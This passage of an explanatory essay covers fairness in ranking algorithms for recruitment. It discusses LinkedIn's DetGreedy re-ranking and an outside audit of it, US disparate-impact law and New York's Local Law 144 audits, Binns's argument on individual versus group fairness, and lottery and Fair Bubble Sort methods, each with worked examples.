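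LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. The proportion of searches that met the minimums throughout rose from 33 to 95 per cent. In the top 100, the worse-represented sex rose from an average of about 77 per cent of its target share to 99 per cent. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all users of the product.

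The test shows that the lists became representative of the members who matched each search, not that more women were hired. Any bias in the matching also biases the target. If women list fewer of their skills and so make up 20 per cent of the matches instead of 30, DetGreedy's target for women is 20 per cent.

Geyik and colleagues wanted every list to meet a group target, a goal they contrast with equity of attention. They argue that representation is easy to explain, and that a recruiter who knows the mix of women and men in a talent pool will see the same mix at the top of the results. They also rejected Singh and Joachims's linear program because it needs a variable for each candidate and position pair, which would probably make searches too slow.

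Behzad, Devic and colleagues examined the system without LinkedIn's knowledge in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025). Using a cheaper version of the recruiting tool, they ran 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected about 26,000 candidates. In the searches where they could retrieve the full list, women were nearly always under-represented in the top 25. The gap almost vanished by about position 75, but many recruiters may not read that far.

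Rounding can explain part of this gap. If women are 20 per cent of the matches, their minimum is zero for the first four positions, and men will fill those positions if they have the higher scores. But once one woman has appeared, the published rule always gives women more than half of their target share, so rounding cannot explain the lowest values Behzad and colleagues report, which are about 22 per cent of the target. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The low values could also come from errors in guessing sex from first names, or from an adjustment for prefixes with no women, since LinkedIn's measure takes the logarithm of the share and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

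### Metrics, causal models and single lists

Designers who would prefer individual fairness still need a similarity metric. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* calls individual fairness highly desirable but hard to define precisely, because the definition depends on what counts as similar. On a site like LinkedIn, the metric would have to compare any two members for any search a recruiter might type.

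Designers of group methods seldom discuss counterfactual fairness, which needs a causal model. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues concentrates on measures that use only associations in the data and includes a single causal framework. Distrust of causal models is a plausible reason for choosing group measures, but those designers rarely give it. Causal models are also difficult to use in practice. In recruitment tests by Rus, de Rijke and Yates, one causal model for 28 occupations worked worse than a separate model for each.

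Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) give a technical reason in *Fair Bubble Sort*. They say that causal and individual methods apply to separate predictions about each person and so cannot handle whole lists. This objection holds for methods that adjust each person's prediction and ignore the sorting that follows, but other methods do handle whole lists. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich's method sorts counterfactual scores into a ranking, and a linear program can impose the Lipschitz condition on a table of position probabilities.

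Group rules are also more practical because anyone who has one ranked list and knows the candidates' groups can check them. Outsiders can seldom see enough draws to check a lottery, and they can seldom rerun the ranker for an attribute-swap test.

A lottery can also meet a group rule on average but break it on particular lists. If a fair coin decides the sex of each person in a top ten, about one list in nine has two or fewer members of one sex. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* notes that the law may require every list to meet the rule when the stakes are high, as in recruitment.

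Group measures are also easier to discuss with people outside the field. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) suggests that this may partly explain the popularity of disparate impact, the measure closest to US employment law.

### Selection rates and the law

In US law, a hiring practice has a disparate impact if it excludes a protected group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. The best-known check is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the ratio is 0.75. Interviewing one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, which meets the threshold.

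As the example shows, small numbers can decide the result. The rule is a rough guide, and an employer that fails it can still defend its practice as job-related and necessary. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not amend the Civil Rights Act, which still lets applicants bring such cases themselves.

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, also relies on comparing rates. It requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. If a tool produces scores, the auditor divides the share of each group that scores above the median by the share for the highest-scoring group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit gives applicants information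 but doesn't pass or fail the tool.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025) applies this method to Eightfold software that scores how well a person matches a job, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Such an audit can miss differences in rank. Suppose a tool's median score is 0.50. All six of Singh and Joachims's job seekers score above it, so the ratio between the women's and men's rates of scoring above the median in this pool is 1, even though the sorted list puts every man above every woman.

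Other parts of the law protect individuals. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers from treating any individual worse because of race or sex. This raises a question similar to the one behind counterfactual fairness, but courts answer it using evidence about a particular decision, without a causal model of the population.

A favorable overall result for a group does not defeat an individual member's discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written test at a lower rate than white employees, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this overall result did not defeat the claims of Black employees whom the test had excluded.

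A 1991 amendment also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores based on race or sex, and in 2025 the court ruled that members of majority groups don't need stronger evidence than others to prove discrimination. If a re-ranking algorithm moves a man down because of his sex, he might rely on these rules, although a search ranking may not count as a test. An employer whose system produces good selection rates can therefore still face claims from individuals.

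### What group rules can miss

Dwork and colleagues warned that a firm could meet a quota by choosing a group's weakest members. *FA\*IR* and DetGreedy make this harder because they rank the members of each group by score. This protects the strongest members only if the scores identify them, and a model's scores may be much less informative for one group than for another.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, by Rastogi and Joachims, gives the example of a clinic looking for people eligible for a medical trial. Group A has 17 candidates with detailed test results, and group B has 8 candidates without them. The model predicts four eligible people in each group but can identify them only in group A. If the clinic reviews four people in proportion to group size, it can expect to find 2.6 eligible people from group A and 0.6 from group B. An eligible person in group A then has a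 65 per cent chance of being reviewed, compared with 15 per cent in group B.

Rastogi and Joachims instead try to give eligible members of both groups the same chance. In the example, a clinic using their ranking finds 1.8 eligible people from group A and 1.2 from group B. That is 3.0 in total instead of 3.2, so the clinic has to review more people to fill the trial.

Group rules also require group labels. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity. When the researchers guessed race from names, using only the categories "white" and "other", the guesses agreed with human judgements 72 per cent of the time. Using more detailed groups is also difficult because the ranking algorithm DetGreedy can guarantee the minimums for at most three groups. With four, two groups may need the same position.

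Some of the alternatives need labels too, including the causal method of Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich.

### Binns on the apparent conflict

Group rules can also cause a particular person to lose a place. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer that adjusts its hiring software because the software favours men. A man who is then refused an interview points out that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ and which disadvantages a decision should correct. Many researchers instead see a conflict between individual and group fairness and look for a compromise.

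Suppose an admissions panel believes that discrimination lowers the test scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points. It could require equal admission rates for the two groups. It could also use individual fairness and add 100 points to group A's scores in the metric that compares applicants, as one of Fleisher's two universities does in adjusting test scores. If the panel believes that the gap comes from applicants' free choices, it loses its reason for either adjustment. Group and individual fairness conflict when people account for discrimination when they choose the group measure but ignore it when they choose the metric.

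Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. An algorithm gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, so it still generalises, but from smaller groups. Someone who wants a decision based on their own circumstances needs a person who can consider facts the software does not have.

The argument is convincing in principle but difficult to apply. The 100 points are an average, so an applicant from group A who had private tutoring gets the same adjustment as one who worked nights to support a family. In rankings, adjusting scores can also even out two groups over many pools, but the strongest candidates in one small pool may all be men by chance. A rule applied to every list would still move some of those men down, and they could not be told that their scores were inflated.

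### Sharing the cost of a group rule

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, by García-Soriano and Bonchi, accepts the group rule and tries to protect the people who lose most from it. In the paper's example, four men and four women compete, and each sex must make up at least half, rounded down, of the top three, the top four, and so on down the ranking.

| Place when sorted | Sex | Relevance | Place in closest valid list | Average place in lottery |
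|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.97 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | Man | 0.93 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Woman | 0.89 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Man | 0.81 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 5 | Man | 0.73 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.72 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | Woman | 0.64 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | Woman | 0.62 | 8 | 7 |

The closest valid list costs one man two places and another man one, while the top two men lose nothing. No single valid list can do better for the worst-off person. García-Soriano and Bonchi instead draw from four valid lists, with probabilities that cost each man an average of 0.75 places. (One of the printed lists has its last two people the wrong way round, and the table uses the corrected order.)

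One algorithm finds the lottery over rankings that gives the worst-off person the best average result, then does the same for the next worst-off, and so on. An organisation could publish the lottery before the draw so that candidates can check their averages.

The drawback is more variation between draws. Half of the time, at least one man falls three places, a larger drop than any in the closest valid list. The lottery also puts the man with a relevance of 0.73 first in 3 draws out of 16. Its expected DCG is 1.6 per cent lower than under sorting, compared with 0.2 per cent lower for the closest valid list.

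The method protects people only from losses caused by the group rule. In this example, it counts how many places each person gains or loses compared with the sorted list. Without a group rule, it would return the sorted list, including any steep drops between similar people. It also assumes that the sorted list is the right starting point, but if prejudice raised the men's scores, moving them down may only remove an unfair advantage.

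### Balanced lists with guaranteed chances

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, by Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, starts from guarantees for each person, such as at least a 30 per cent chance of appearing on the first page of results. The algorithm then draws lists so that each person gets their guaranteed chance and every list meets the group rule.

Turning a table of chances into actual lists is the hard part. Suppose two men and two women each have an even chance of reaching the top two places. A coin flip could put either both men or both women there, which would give everyone the right chance but make every list one-sided. If the coin instead chose between two pairs, each with one man and one woman, the chances would stay the same and every list would be mixed at the top. The Birkhoff and von Neumann procedure can produce either lottery, because it ignores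 groups. Gorantla and colleagues extend it so that every list meets the group rule.

For the six job seekers, a simple lottery can satisfy both individual and group fairness. It pairs each man with a woman at random, shuffles the pairs, and tosses a coin to order each pair. Everyone then has the same chance of every position, so the Lipschitz condition holds, and positions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 each have one man and one woman. Expected DCG is only about 0.8 per cent lower than under sorting, because the candidates are almost equally relevant.

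Gorantla and colleagues prove a general limit on how much expected DCG their lottery can lose. If the group rule applies to blocks of two positions, the lottery keeps at least 81 per cent of the best expected DCG possible under the same rules. For blocks of ten, the formula guarantees only 45 per cent. The lottery did much better in tests, losing at most 6 per cent compared with earlier methods, which did not always meet both sets of rules.

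The guarantees apply to blocks, not to positions within them, so a candidate could reach the first page as often as promised and always come last on it. Somebody also has to decide what chances to guarantee. In the tests, these chances came from the uncertain-merit approach of Singh, Kempe and Joachims.

### Age and income without groups

Most group rules divide people into categories, which works badly for age or income. A rule that compares people under 40 with everyone else puts a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different groups, but the 41-year-old and a 64-year-old in the same one. Ferrara and colleagues avoid such cut-offs by comparing every pair of candidates. A ranking is perfectly fair by their measure if the older person ranks higher in as many pairs as the younger person does.

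Fair Bubble Sort starts with the list sorted by score. To balance a ranking by age, it swaps neighbours until the number of pairs in which the younger person ranks higher is close enough to the number in which the older person does. Suppose four applicants are 28, 35, 47 and 60 years old, with scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.79. The younger person ranks higher in all six pairs. Each swap reverses one pair, so three swaps leave three pairs each way.

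One version of the algorithm always makes the swap with the smallest difference in score:

| Swap | Difference in score | New order by age |
|---|---|---|
| 47 and 60 | 0.01 | 28, 35, 60, 47 |
| 28 and 35 | 0.02 | 35, 28, 60, 47 |
| 28 and 60 | 0.11 | 35, 60, 28, 47 |

Ferrara and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches the required level of fairness with the fewest possible reversed pairs when all swaps count equally. They have only partial guarantees for the version that uses score differences. On four real data sets, the algorithm gave better trade-offs between fairness and closeness to the original order than methods that first divide people into groups.

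The measure still describes the whole list, so it does not protect individuals. In the example, the applicant with the highest score falls to third place. Moving the 60-year-old to the top would also produce an even split, while leaving the other three in order from youngest to oldest. A ranking could favour middle-aged people over both the young and the old and still score as almost perfectly fair, because the pairs in which the older person ranks higher would cancel those in which the younger person does.
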